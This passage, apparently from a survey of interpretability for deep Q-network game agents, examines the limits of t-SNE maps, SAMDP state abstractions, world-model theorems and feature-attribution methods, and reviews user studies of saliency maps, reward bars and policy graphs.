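t-SNE can draw the same map for data with clear clusters and data with almost none. Suppose that points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. The silhouette score is $(3-1)/3\approx0.67$, which indicates clear clusters. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to about 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the silhouette score to 0.004, which indicates almost no clustering, but the map still shows two groups with the same gap between them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* applies this construction to measurements of 2,638 cells and gets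 a nearly indistinguishable map from data with far weaker clusters. It also proves that any map t-SNE can produce can also come from points whose squared distances are all within 1% of one another, or within any smaller tolerance.

The most extreme cases cannot arise in a DQN. The general construction may need almost as many dimensions as points, but the last hidden layer has only 512 units, which Baram and colleagues reduced to 50 numbers before running t-SNE. In 50 dimensions, 120,000 points can't all be equally far apart, even to within 1%. The reduction also breaks the exact cancellation, but it doesn't remove the problem. With 1,000 artificial points reduced in the same way, data sets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar maps.

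Li and Mossel prove that if more than three points are all equally far apart, the flat map that minimises the t-SNE loss puts them all in the same place. Equal distances make all the $p_{ij}$ equal, so the loss reaches zero only if all the $q_{ij}$ are equal too, which requires equal distances on the map. At most three separate points in a plane can be equally far from one another, so with more points the distances must all be zero. Li and Mossel extend this to random points on a high-dimensional sphere, assuming the same fixed width for every point, and show that the best map puts nearly all of them in a tiny disc.

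Real t-SNE maps don't look like that, partly because t-SNE stops at the first arrangement that small shifts can't improve. Li and Mossel tested t-SNE on a sphere with a band around the middle removed. Their experiments mostly suggest that it separates the two halves but places many points within each half beside points that were never close to them. Some of this is unavoidable in any flat map. If 120,000 dots fill a disc evenly, neighbouring dots are only about a two-hundredth of the disc's radius apart, so every dot has close neighbours whether or not it had any in the original space.

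In contrast, t-SNE understates extreme outliers. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* measures how extreme an outlier is by dividing its gap from the other points by the width of that whole group. However large this ratio is in the data, it can't be much above 3.27 on a finished map of many points, and in practice it rarely exceeds 0.2. This is because t-SNE gives each point a fixed minimum total similarity to the others, so a point that drifts too far away is always pulled back. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while principal component analysis kept most of them apart.

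A few badly placed points can also hide real clusters. In 2,000 dimensions, the centre of a data set is closer to most points than they are to one another. Adding one point at the centre of a data set of 400 points in two clusters destroyed the two islands.

For a DQN map, these results weaken some readings more than others, and an analyst can test each reading on the activations themselves.

| Reading of the map | Why the map is not enough | Check on the 512 activations |
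|---|---|---|
| A wide gap means that the network separates two situations sharply | Weak and strong clusters can give the same map | Compute the silhouette score and compare it with that of an untrained network |
| Neighbouring dots are alike to the network | A flat map creates false neighbours | Find each state's nearest neighbours and count how many share its label |
| The agent met no unusual situations | t-SNE pulls outliers into the crowd | List the states farthest from their nearest neighbours |
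| A shapeless map means that the network has no clusters | A few central points can merge the islands | Remove the points that are neighbours to most others and redraw the map |

The false-cluster theorem does not undermine the claim that a Seaquest network distinguishes states with a diver on board, because adding a constant to the squared distances does not change which points are nearest. The claim holds if most of the nearest neighbours of a diver state also have a diver on board, however large the gap between groups on the map is. The claim that a DQN's features form well-separated groups is about the gap itself, so testing it requires the silhouette score.

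The SAMDP has the same weakness because its clusters come from the map. Its inertia criterion uses map coordinates, so two networks with identical maps and value estimates would get identical scores, even if only one had distinct clusters in its activations.

### When merged states still form a Markov model

Even a perfect clustering may merge the wrong states. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the SAMDP may not be Markovian, and the theory of state abstraction gives conditions under which a merged model is Markovian. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five criteria for merging states, from strict to loose. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) applies them to a series of related problems and summarises what each one guarantees. "Optimal" in the table means optimal in the original problem.

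| Merged states must share | Planning with the merged model | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each cluster, for every action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q-values under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal Q-values | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May never settle, but its preferred actions are optimal |
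| The best action only | Can be worse than optimal | Can settle on a policy that is worse than optimal |

Only the strictest criterion, called model-irrelevance, makes the merged problem a true MDP. To see why, consider how one calculates the merged transition probabilities. In lecture slides on state abstraction, Hanna gives the formula

$$\bar p(c'\mid c,a)=\sum_{s\in c}w(s)\sum_{s'\in c'}p(s'\mid s,a)$$

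where $c$ and $c'$ are clusters and the weights $w(s)$ divide cluster $c$ among its members. The inner sum is the chance of moving from one particular member, $s$, into cluster $c'$. If this chance is the same for every member, the weights make no difference. Otherwise the answer depends on which member the agent is likely to be in, and that usually depends on where it came from. A Markov model has no place for that information.

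Suppose a Breakout agent digs its tunnel on the left in half of its games and on the right in the other half. Let L and R be the states just before the left and right tunnels open, and assume each action has the same optimal Q-value in both. Merging L and R then still allows optimal planning, but the merged model makes false predictions. The ball always emerges above the wall on the side where the agent dug, yet the model predicts that it will emerge on the right in half of the games where the agent dug on the left.

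Merging states only because they share the same best action can lead to wrong decisions as well as wrong predictions. Suppose that in state S, going left gives a reward of 0 and leads to X, while going right gives a reward of 1 and leads to Y. The game ends after one move from X or Y. Going left from either state gives −1, while going right gives 10 from X and 0 from Y. The best move in S is therefore left, for a total reward of 10. But going right is best in both X and Y, so this criterion allows them to be merged. Both moves from S then lead to the same merged state, so going right looks better by exactly one point, whatever that state is worth. A planner using the merged model would go right and get a total of 1 instead of 10.

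Walsh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a gridworld whose state includes a position, a colour and a counter. The best-action criterion kept only the horizontal position. This gave the smallest model, but planning with it produced a suboptimal policy in the full problem.

Where does a DQN fit into this scheme? If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations for two states and $w_a$ is the list of weights that turns activations into the Q-value of action $a$, the estimates can differ by at most

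$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|\le\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

Merging states with nearly equal activations is therefore close to merging them by Q-value, though these Q-values are the network's estimates, not the optimal ones. The merged states may still lead to different clusters. If the clusters come from a t-SNE map, even the closeness in Q-value isn't guaranteed, because two points can be neighbours on the map without having similar activations.

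Exact matches are rare in practice, so researchers have also studied approximate merging. Abel and colleagues bounded how much performance can be lost by merging nearly identical states. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* adds such bounds for bisimulation. According to the paper, model-irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the other way round, so bisimulation allows larger clusters. Hanna, however, treats the two terms as synonyms. The bounds limit how badly a policy planned on the small model can do in the full problem, but they don't establish that the agent actually follows a given path through an SAMDP graph.

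An analyst can test that with the recordings by counting where the agent went after each cluster, separately for each cluster it had come from. If the previous cluster makes the next one much easier to predict, the graph needs more clusters or a longer memory, such as a prefix tree. In the Breakout example, the merged state has two equally likely exits overall, but the side where the agent was digging determines which exit it takes.

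### Whether a good player must have a model of the game

Baram and colleagues cited the internal model principle from control theory as a reason to expect a readable model inside a DQN. They summarised the principle as "Every good key must be a model of the lock it opens". In its mathematical form, a system that solves a control task must contain a part that can predict the dynamics it faces. They claimed that a DQN learns a model of its game without being trained to, and that the SAMDP approximates this model.

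They did not prove that a DQN meets the conditions of the principle, and there is good reason to doubt that playing well is enough to meet them. Danesh and colleagues reduced Atari agents to fixed lists of actions, which predict nothing, and the lists scored just as well. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of a related result, the good regulator theorem. They argue that the theorem shows only that the best regulator has a deterministic policy, which it then counts as a "model" of the environment. That definition would count the policy of the Freeway agent that always moves up as a model of the traffic.

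Richens and colleagues prove a more demanding result, in which a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities themselves. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the whole state and can reach any state from any other. The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and the goal's depth is the length of that sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

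From such an agent, one can recover the probability $p$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, using nothing but the agent's choices:

1. Choose a number of attempts, $N$, and a threshold, $k$.
2. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can begin with action $a$, then try the transition $N$ times and reach $s'$ at most $k$ times. Or it can begin with another action, $b$, then try the transition $N$ times and reach $s'$ more than $k$ times.
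3. Record only the agent's first action, which reveals the option it is pursuing.
4. Repeat this for every $k$ from 0 to $N$, and find the value $k^*$ at which the agent switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$". The estimate of $p$ is $k^*/N$.

Suppose that $p=0.3$ and $N=10$. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38, so with $k=2$ a perfect agent bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is 0.65, so with $k=3$ it switches, and the estimate is $3/10$. The switch happens at the median number of successes, which is always close to $Np$. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two options are similar enough for its failure rate to permit the mistake. A standard inequality on how far a random count strays from its average then gives the error bound:

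$$\left|\hat p-p\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten attempts correspond to a depth of $n=21$, so for a perfect agent the bound is about 0.14. With 1,000 attempts it falls to 0.014. If the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success, the bound for ten attempts rises to 0.20. Rare events are harder to recover because the permitted error may be many times larger than their probability, so an agent can satisfy the theorem and still be wrong about a transition that occurs one time in a thousand.

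Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumptions. Even so, the average error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ was the depth that an agent could handle with little average loss. They also proved that one cannot infer anything about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent whose goals concern only the next state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the situation and to less general agents than the original theorem required.

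The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary DQN because the network has no input for a goal. Its only objective is the reward it was trained on, so nobody can offer it a bet on where the ball will go. The procedure also needs the agent to return to the same state repeatedly, and Breakout doesn't meet this condition because broken bricks don't come back until the next screen or game.

Could one use the Q-values instead, since they contain more information than the choice of action? Suppose that an action leads to state C with probability $p$ and to state D otherwise, that both are worth 10, and that the move itself earns nothing. The Q-value of the action is then

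$$\gamma\left(10p+10(1-p)\right)=10\gamma$$

for every $p$. A network can have perfectly correct Q-values that contain no information about which state comes next. A single reward only forces it to distinguish futures that differ in value, whereas a large set of goals forces it to distinguish C from D.

None of this proves that a DQN lacks a model of its game, but evidence for one has to come from its activations. The SAMDP is only weak evidence, because its clusters come from the network but the analyst estimates its transition probabilities by counting moves in the recordings. Richens and colleagues raise a similar concern about probes, since it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

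### What attribution scores can't settle

Saliency maps belong to a larger family of feature attribution methods, which give every input a score for its contribution to the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the most widely used members of this family can be no better than guessing. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for a set of reference inputs, called the baseline:

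$$\sum_j\Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is the input being explained, $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. The best-known examples are SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivative along a straight path from the baseline, often a black image, to the input.

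A network with one input is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. Completeness then forces the score to be $f(1)-f(0)$. Three different functions all get a score of 0:

| Function | Score | Slope at 1 | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)=\lvert x-0.5\rvert$ | 0 | 1 | Output rises |
| $f(x)=-\lvert x-0.5\rvert$ | 0 | −1 | Output falls |
| $f(x)=0$ | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

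The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near the actual input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a function that has both by bending it somewhere between the actual input and the baseline. This requires the baseline to include inputs outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of networks to be flexible enough to contain such functions, which is generally true of networks like the DQN.

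They state the result in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide whether the output depends on a feature. Its sensitivity is the chance of detecting a real dependence, and its specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none, both in the worst case. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

so a test that detects 90% of real dependences may also raise a false alarm 90% of the time. Ignoring the network and answering "yes" nine times out of ten does equally well.

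The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, including the Jacobian maps drawn for DQNs, because they are not complete. In the table above, the slope distinguishes all three functions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient can perfectly separate features that affect the output from those that don't. This guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes, as the earlier example of two escape routes from a ghost illustrated. Jacobian maps also discard the sign, so they can't distinguish the function that rises from the one that falls. The blur maps, SARFA and LIME aren't complete either, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has established mathematically when methods that alter the input are reliable.

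The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image data sets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image networks were classifiers, and the test changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range, a smaller change than removing an enemy. But a DQN also takes images as input, so the fact that the theorem doesn't cover its Jacobian maps is no reason to trust them more.

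Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on many altered inputs. Suppose that the output can't change faster than a rate $L$ as a feature changes. To find out whether changing the feature by up to $\delta$ ever moves the output by $\varepsilon$ or more, one tries $n$ random values. This never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

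With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five tries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten pixels.

Questions about a game can take much less computation to answer than questions about arbitrary pixels, because the game can display only certain things. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that their Breakout agent depended on the score digits. The score display has three digits, so for any recorded moment, 1,000 altered screens cover every score it could show. Running the network on all of them, with the same score in each of the four frames, would settle whether the digits can change the agent's move at that moment. Repeating this for a sample of moments would show how often they do.

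## Studies with people: specialists and non-experts

Sam Greydanus wrote in 2017 that t-SNE plots, Jacobian maps and the small MDP extracted from a DQN explain its policy well to experts, but that a non-expert could not learn much from them. He and his colleagues gave two reasons in their 2018 paper. Understanding such pictures requires specialist concepts like embeddings, which are maps that place similar data points near each other. The SAMDP work also emphasises t-SNE clusters and statistics about states and actions, which Greydanus's group considered uninformative to anyone without a machine-learning background.

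Puri and colleagues repeated the claim in 2019 in nearly the same words, including the demand that explanations suit "the untrained eye". Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that people who are not experts in reinforcement learning would struggle to extract meaningful information from Zahavy and colleagues' viewer. *AutoDOViz* (2023) makes the same complaint about a group of visual tools, including one built for DQNs. Greydanus, Puri, Sequeira and their co-authors all treated the point as obvious and cited no study in which non-experts had tried and failed to read such a picture. Each group then offered a more accessible method of its own.

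### What each explanation demands of its reader

The claim is plausible, because each of these explanations requires knowledge that the picture itself doesn't supply.

| Explanation | What the reader must already know | A natural misreading |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE map | Each dot is a moment of play, placed according to the network's 512 activations. The axes mean nothing, and the gaps are unreliable. | Two distant islands are situations that the network separates sharply. |
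| SAMDP graph | Each node is a cluster of moments, shown as an average image. The arrows record how often the agent took each route, and rare routes are missing. | A route without an arrow never happens. |
| Jacobian map | Brightness is the size of a derivative, which measures the response to a tiny change in one pixel. | The agent is looking at the bright object and recognises it. |
| Distilled tree | Each question tests a particular input, in particular units. The tree is a copy and may disagree with the network. | The questions in the tree are the network's reasons. |

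The tree is the easiest of the four to follow, since anyone can answer a series of yes-or-no questions. Training helps people decode the picture, but it evidently doesn't prevent them from concluding too much from it. Researchers also make misreadings listed in the last column. They treat t-SNE distances as meaningful and, as Atrey and colleagues found, seldom test what they read into saliency maps.

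### A survey of 31 students

Greydanus and colleagues tested their blur maps on 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of two Breakout agents that played almost identically. One agent relied on the planted hint pixels, while the control agent relied on the game itself. The students answered questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps added and answered again.

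| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of people who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Several students said they changed their minds when they saw that the first agent attended mainly to "the green dots", which were the hints.

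Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the change could come from watching the agents a second time or from being prompted to reconsider. A second group that watched the plain videos twice would have controlled for this. The paper also reports no significance test, and readers can't run one from the published percentages because these don't show how many students switched in each direction. If seven students switched to the right answer and none switched away, random switching would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.6% of the time. If nine switched to it and two switched away, it would do so about 6.5% of the time.

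The students did better at the simpler question of which visual information each agent mainly used. With the plain video, 21 of the 31 said the hint-reading agent used the ball, but with saliency, 21 said it used the hint pixels. Only 18 then picked the other agent as more robust, so at least three students recognised the shortcut without concluding that it made the agent less robust.

The survey modestly supports the idea that blur maps help non-experts spot a clearly visible shortcut. It doesn't test the claim about the older tools, because no participant saw a t-SNE map, an SAMDP or a Jacobian map.

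### Reward bars and saliency

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger experiment with proper comparison groups. Besides saliency maps, they tested reward bars, which avoid embeddings and derivatives altogether. If a game gives rewards for several kinds of event, the designers can train a separate network for each kind, $c$, and add up the results:

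$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose that attacking a large fort is worth 120 points for damage to enemies and −50 for damage to friends, while attacking a small fort is worth 80 and −5. The totals are 70 and 75, so the agent attacks the small fort. A bar for each component lets a viewer see that the large fort offered more points for damage to enemies but put friends at greater risk. But the network has to learn the components separately during training. The Atari networks in the case studies learned only a total, from clipped rewards, so they would have to be retrained before anyone could draw reward bars for them.

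The 124 participants were again from Oregon State. Anderson and colleagues excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, so the participants were not experts in machine learning. But they were hardly typical members of the public, since 63 studied engineering and 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

Each participant followed an agent through 14 decisions in a purpose-built strategy game, in which a tank has to attack something in one of four quadrants. For each decision, they predicted the target before seeing what the agent did. One group saw no explanation, another saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. The saliency method altered whole objects, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, instead of blurring pixels. The experimenters told participants that saliency was "like where the eyeballs of the AI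 fall". This description is memorable, but it encourages the misreading that Atrey and colleagues warned about.

At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions using a rubric, awarding 25 points for each of four basic ideas, such as attacking foes and not friends.

| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
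| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

Of the three groups given explanations, only the one that saw both kinds did significantly better than the control group. The published statistics imply that these two groups' average scores differed by about 23 points, with a standard deviation of about 31 points within each group. The average benefit was sizeable, but many people who saw both explanations still scored below some of the control group. The scoring rubric may also somewhat favour people who saw the reward bars. One of its four ideas is that the agent maximises its score, which is roughly what the bars show, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this idea had seen them.

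### What the extra information cost

The descriptions in the longer account of the experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, are more revealing than the averages. Eight participants noticed that the agent was "paranoid": it expected heavy penalties for hurting friends even when it attacked an enemy. This was a real flaw in its estimates, and it came from the training rule:

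$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left(R_c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each experience shifts the estimate, $R_c$ is the reward of type $c$, and $a'$ is the agent's actual next action. A DQN's target uses the best next action instead. During training this agent sometimes attacked at random to explore, so penalties for hitting friends entered the estimates and stayed there after the random attacks had stopped. Non-experts can find a subtle fault like this in a network's value estimates, but only eight of the 124 mentioned it, all of whom had seen the reward bars.

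The saliency maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 who noticed, 10 had seen the maps.

No group got better at predicting the agent's next move over the 14 decisions, and each group did best at some of them. At three decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the control group, who had none, predicted best. One person in the control group got one of these right by guessing that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while a person with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, the friend-or-enemy map and the enemies' health, and got it wrong. At another decision, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, everyone in the reward-bar group was wrong.

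People who saw reward bars also rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. However, this group saw four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group saw one, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of combining two kinds of explanation from the effect of showing more of one kind.

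Many participants who saw the reward bars began to predict the next set of bars and worked out the agent's move from that. Those who saw only the bars also referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups. An explanation can therefore draw attention away from the situation it is supposed to explain. But the bars may have partly made up for missing experience, because a background in gaming or engineering was associated with better descriptions among participants who saw no bars and made little difference among those who did.

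### Choosing which moments to show

The students in these two studies watched agents that were not DQNs. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues trained three DQNs to play Pacman with different rewards and showed them to 133 people recruited online. One earned the normal score, one earned points only for power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

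Participants saw short video summaries of each agent, built from five moments with ten frames of play before and after each. Half of them saw moments drawn at random from recorded games. The other half saw moments chosen by a method called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks moments when the Q-values of the available actions differ widely and skips any that resemble one already chosen. VIPER similarly uses differences in Q-values to decide which states matter for training a tree. Half of each group also saw saliency maps over the video.

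The participants had to pick out the objects that mattered most to each agent, describe its strategy, and choose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf. Those who saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked the right objects significantly more often and were more satisfied. Among participants who saw no saliency maps, those with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also chose the better agent significantly more often. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to any of the main results, though there were trends towards better descriptions of strategy when the maps accompanied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV moments and better choices of agent when they accompanied random moments.

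Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. One wrote, "I don't know if I would prefer an AI that 'looked' around more". This participant understood what the map was meant to show but didn't know what to conclude from it. Huber and colleagues point out that drawing a conclusion is easier with image classifiers, where a viewer only has to check whether the highlighted object is the right one. With an agent, the viewer also has to work out how the highlighted region affects a long series of moves.

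Sequeira and Gervasio also found that the choice of moments strongly affects how people judge an agent. They made video summaries of agents with different strengths and weaknesses and asked people what each agent was good at. Showing only good moments, or only bad ones, gave viewers the wrong expectations. Summaries that mixed common and rare situations gave a more accurate impression of the agent's general ability. By the same reasoning, a specialist who illustrates a saliency method with two well-chosen frames may mislead other specialists.

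*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaces the saliency maps in this design with reward bars. In studies with two environments, the bars substantially improved people's understanding of what an agent preferred, while the HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped less than they had in earlier work. The paper offers two explanations for the difference between bars and maps. People often struggle to infer much from what an agent attends to, and a saliency map may not be faithful to the network, whereas the agent uses the values shown in the bars to choose its moves.

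### When a saliency map makes people worse

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players of intermediate to strong club level. Each puzzle came either without a saliency map or with one meant to explain the move chosen by the program Stockfish.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67 seconds |
| Blur-map formula, adapted to chess | 40.84% | 71 seconds |
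| Change in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.60% | 102 seconds |

Two of the three kinds of map left players worse off than having no map. Maps made with the blur-map formula confused chess players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic, though the same formula had helped students spot hint pixels. In Puri and colleagues' own figures, players with the maps in the last row solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took longer over them, although the paper describes these maps as marginally better than none.

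These results measure how useful a map is as a hint, not how well it explains the program. The experiment still gives reason not to assume that an extra picture is harmless, since these players knew the game far better than most laypeople know Breakout.

### A direct test of the SAMDP-style graph

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) were the first to test the claim about cluster graphs with lay readers. In *CAPS*, they developed a policy graph with a written description of each node and compared it with two older kinds of graph, one modelled on the work of Zahavy and colleagues.

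CAPS starts from at most 500 recorded steps. To find clusters, it scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. Regions that the tree identifies as full of real points become clusters, and cutting the tree at a lower or higher level gives fewer or more of them. The program picks the height $l$ that minimises

$$\zeta(C_l)+\frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c\in C_l}H(\Pi(c))+\alpha|C_l|$$

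where $C_l$ is the set of clusters at that height. The first term, $\zeta$, is a value error inspired by the one used for the SAMDP. The second is the average entropy of the agent's actions within a cluster, which is low if the agent nearly always does the same thing there. The third penalises large graphs, with $\alpha$ setting how heavily.

CAPS builds its descriptions from statements that a person writes in advance, such as "on the left slope" or "moving right quickly", each with a rule for checking it. It labels a cluster with the statements that hold in a large enough share of the cluster's states. It joins two statements with "and" if they are strongly correlated within the cluster, and otherwise with "or". This joining method can produce odd labels. For example, if two statements each hold in 95% of the states but vary independently, CAPS joins them with "or" even though both are true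 in at least 90% of the states.

McCalmon and colleagues recruited 120 online workers and assumed no knowledge of machine learning. They used MountainCar, where the agent has to back up the left slope to gain enough speed for the right one. Each worker saw a single frame and a graph, and had to say which node matched the frame. After learning the correct node, the worker had to say what the agent would do next. These are the results for all responses:

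| Graph shown | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy-style | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives more dramatic figures, 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but these cover only the 20 slowest responses in each group.

The Zahavy-style graph was hard for lay readers, but "uninformative" is too strong. Even after learning which node they were looking at, fewer than half could work out the agent's next action. Without a graph, however, only one response in 33 was right, because the obvious but wrong answer in MountainCar is to drive towards the flag. The Zahavy-style graph raised this to 47%. Some of that rise may have come only from people doubting the obvious answer, since random guesses among the three actions would be right a third of the time.

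CAPS differs from the Zahavy-style graph both in how it forms clusters and in having written labels. The experimenters did not test the labels on the older graph, so it is unclear which difference made CAPS better, but the labels probably mattered more. They are easy to write for MountainCar, where the state is just a position and a speed. For Seaquest, someone would first have to write a program that detects a diver on board, as Zahavy and colleagues did for their maps. The arrows in an SAMDP of an Atari game also represent skills instead of single actions, so the question about the next action would have had to be asked differently. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, later added counterfactuals to the method, which describe how the agent would behave if the situation were different.

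None of these experiments gave people a decision tree distilled from a network. The user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite compared how easy models are to follow. They didn't test whether a tree helps people understand a DQN. To test that, an experimenter would have to ask people to predict the DQN's moves, including those that differ from the tree's.

### What people prefer and what helps them

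Recent studies have made more use of written explanations. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) describe SySLLM, which uses a language model to write a summary of an agent's policy. In a large user study, 75.5% of participants preferred these summaries to demonstration-based explanations. An earlier version of the paper, *From Actions to Words* (2025), also reports a more objective task, in which participants identified agents from their summaries at least as well with text as with demonstrations.

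SySLLM depends on a captioning program that turns each state into words. Captioning is straightforward in a simulator that records where everything is. For an agent whose only input is pixels, it requires an object detector or a vision-language model, whose mistakes would end up in the summary. The language model works from captions of the agent's play, not from the network's activations, so its summaries are not evidence of what the network represents.

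People's preferences are a poor guide to how well they understand an explanation. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study in which 20 people tried two kinds of summary of how several agents divide up their tasks. One was a set of abstract policy graphs placed side by side, and the other was a new format designed to show how the agents coordinate. Participants answered questions about coordination better with the new format, but rated it hardly any higher. The paper suggests that they liked the graphs' familiar flowchart layout. Bauer and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between preference and performance with their robot graphs.

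### Do the tools help specialists?

The claim about non-experts implies that experts can use the older tools. Most of the evidence for this comes from developers of visual tools for machine learning, who usually show a finished system to a few specialists and report how the specialists used it.

*DQNViz* shows a DQN's training on Atari games, mainly Breakout, at four levels of detail, so that an analyst can look for patterns in the agent's actions and rewards. Its developers worked through several case studies with deep-learning experts and concluded that the system can help experts understand, diagnose and potentially improve DQNs. The abstract gives neither the number of experts nor any measure of the improvement. *DRLViz* (2019) displays the memory of an agent that navigates and collects items in the shooting game Doom, and its abstract mentions an evaluation by experts but gives no numbers.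 When an expert finds something with a tool, a case study can't show whether they would have found it just as quickly by watching the agent play.

The system in *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) is more like the 2016 viewer. It places states or activations on a two-dimensional map, draws each game as a path across the map and links the points to a chart of the rewards. Eight reinforcement learning experts evaluated it, and the researchers concluded that it was effective for finding states of interest, comparing policies and reasoning about an agent's decisions. The evaluation wasn't entirely independent, because it included the experts whom the researchers had interviewed to decide what the system should do.

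The interviews may be the more useful part, because they took place before the experts had seen the system. The experts in this small sample mostly judged their agents by performance figures and by watching videos. They had used attribution maps, such as saliency maps, only for a few special cases, although Greydanus and colleagues had presented saliency five years earlier as the accessible alternative to tools for experts. The experts considered attribution maps valuable in principle, but some doubted their validity. They also didn't expect much benefit from studying individual activations.

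None of the three abstracts mentions a comparison with specialists who had only the recordings, so they don't establish that such a tool helps specialists predict an agent's moves or find its faults. The robot study by Bauer and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison, and its graph did not improve people's decisions.

The hint-pixel agents would suit a proper test. An experimenter could give them to specialists who knew nothing about the hints, show some t-SNE maps, SAMDP graphs or saliency maps and the rest only recordings, and measure how many in each group found the shortcut and how long they took.
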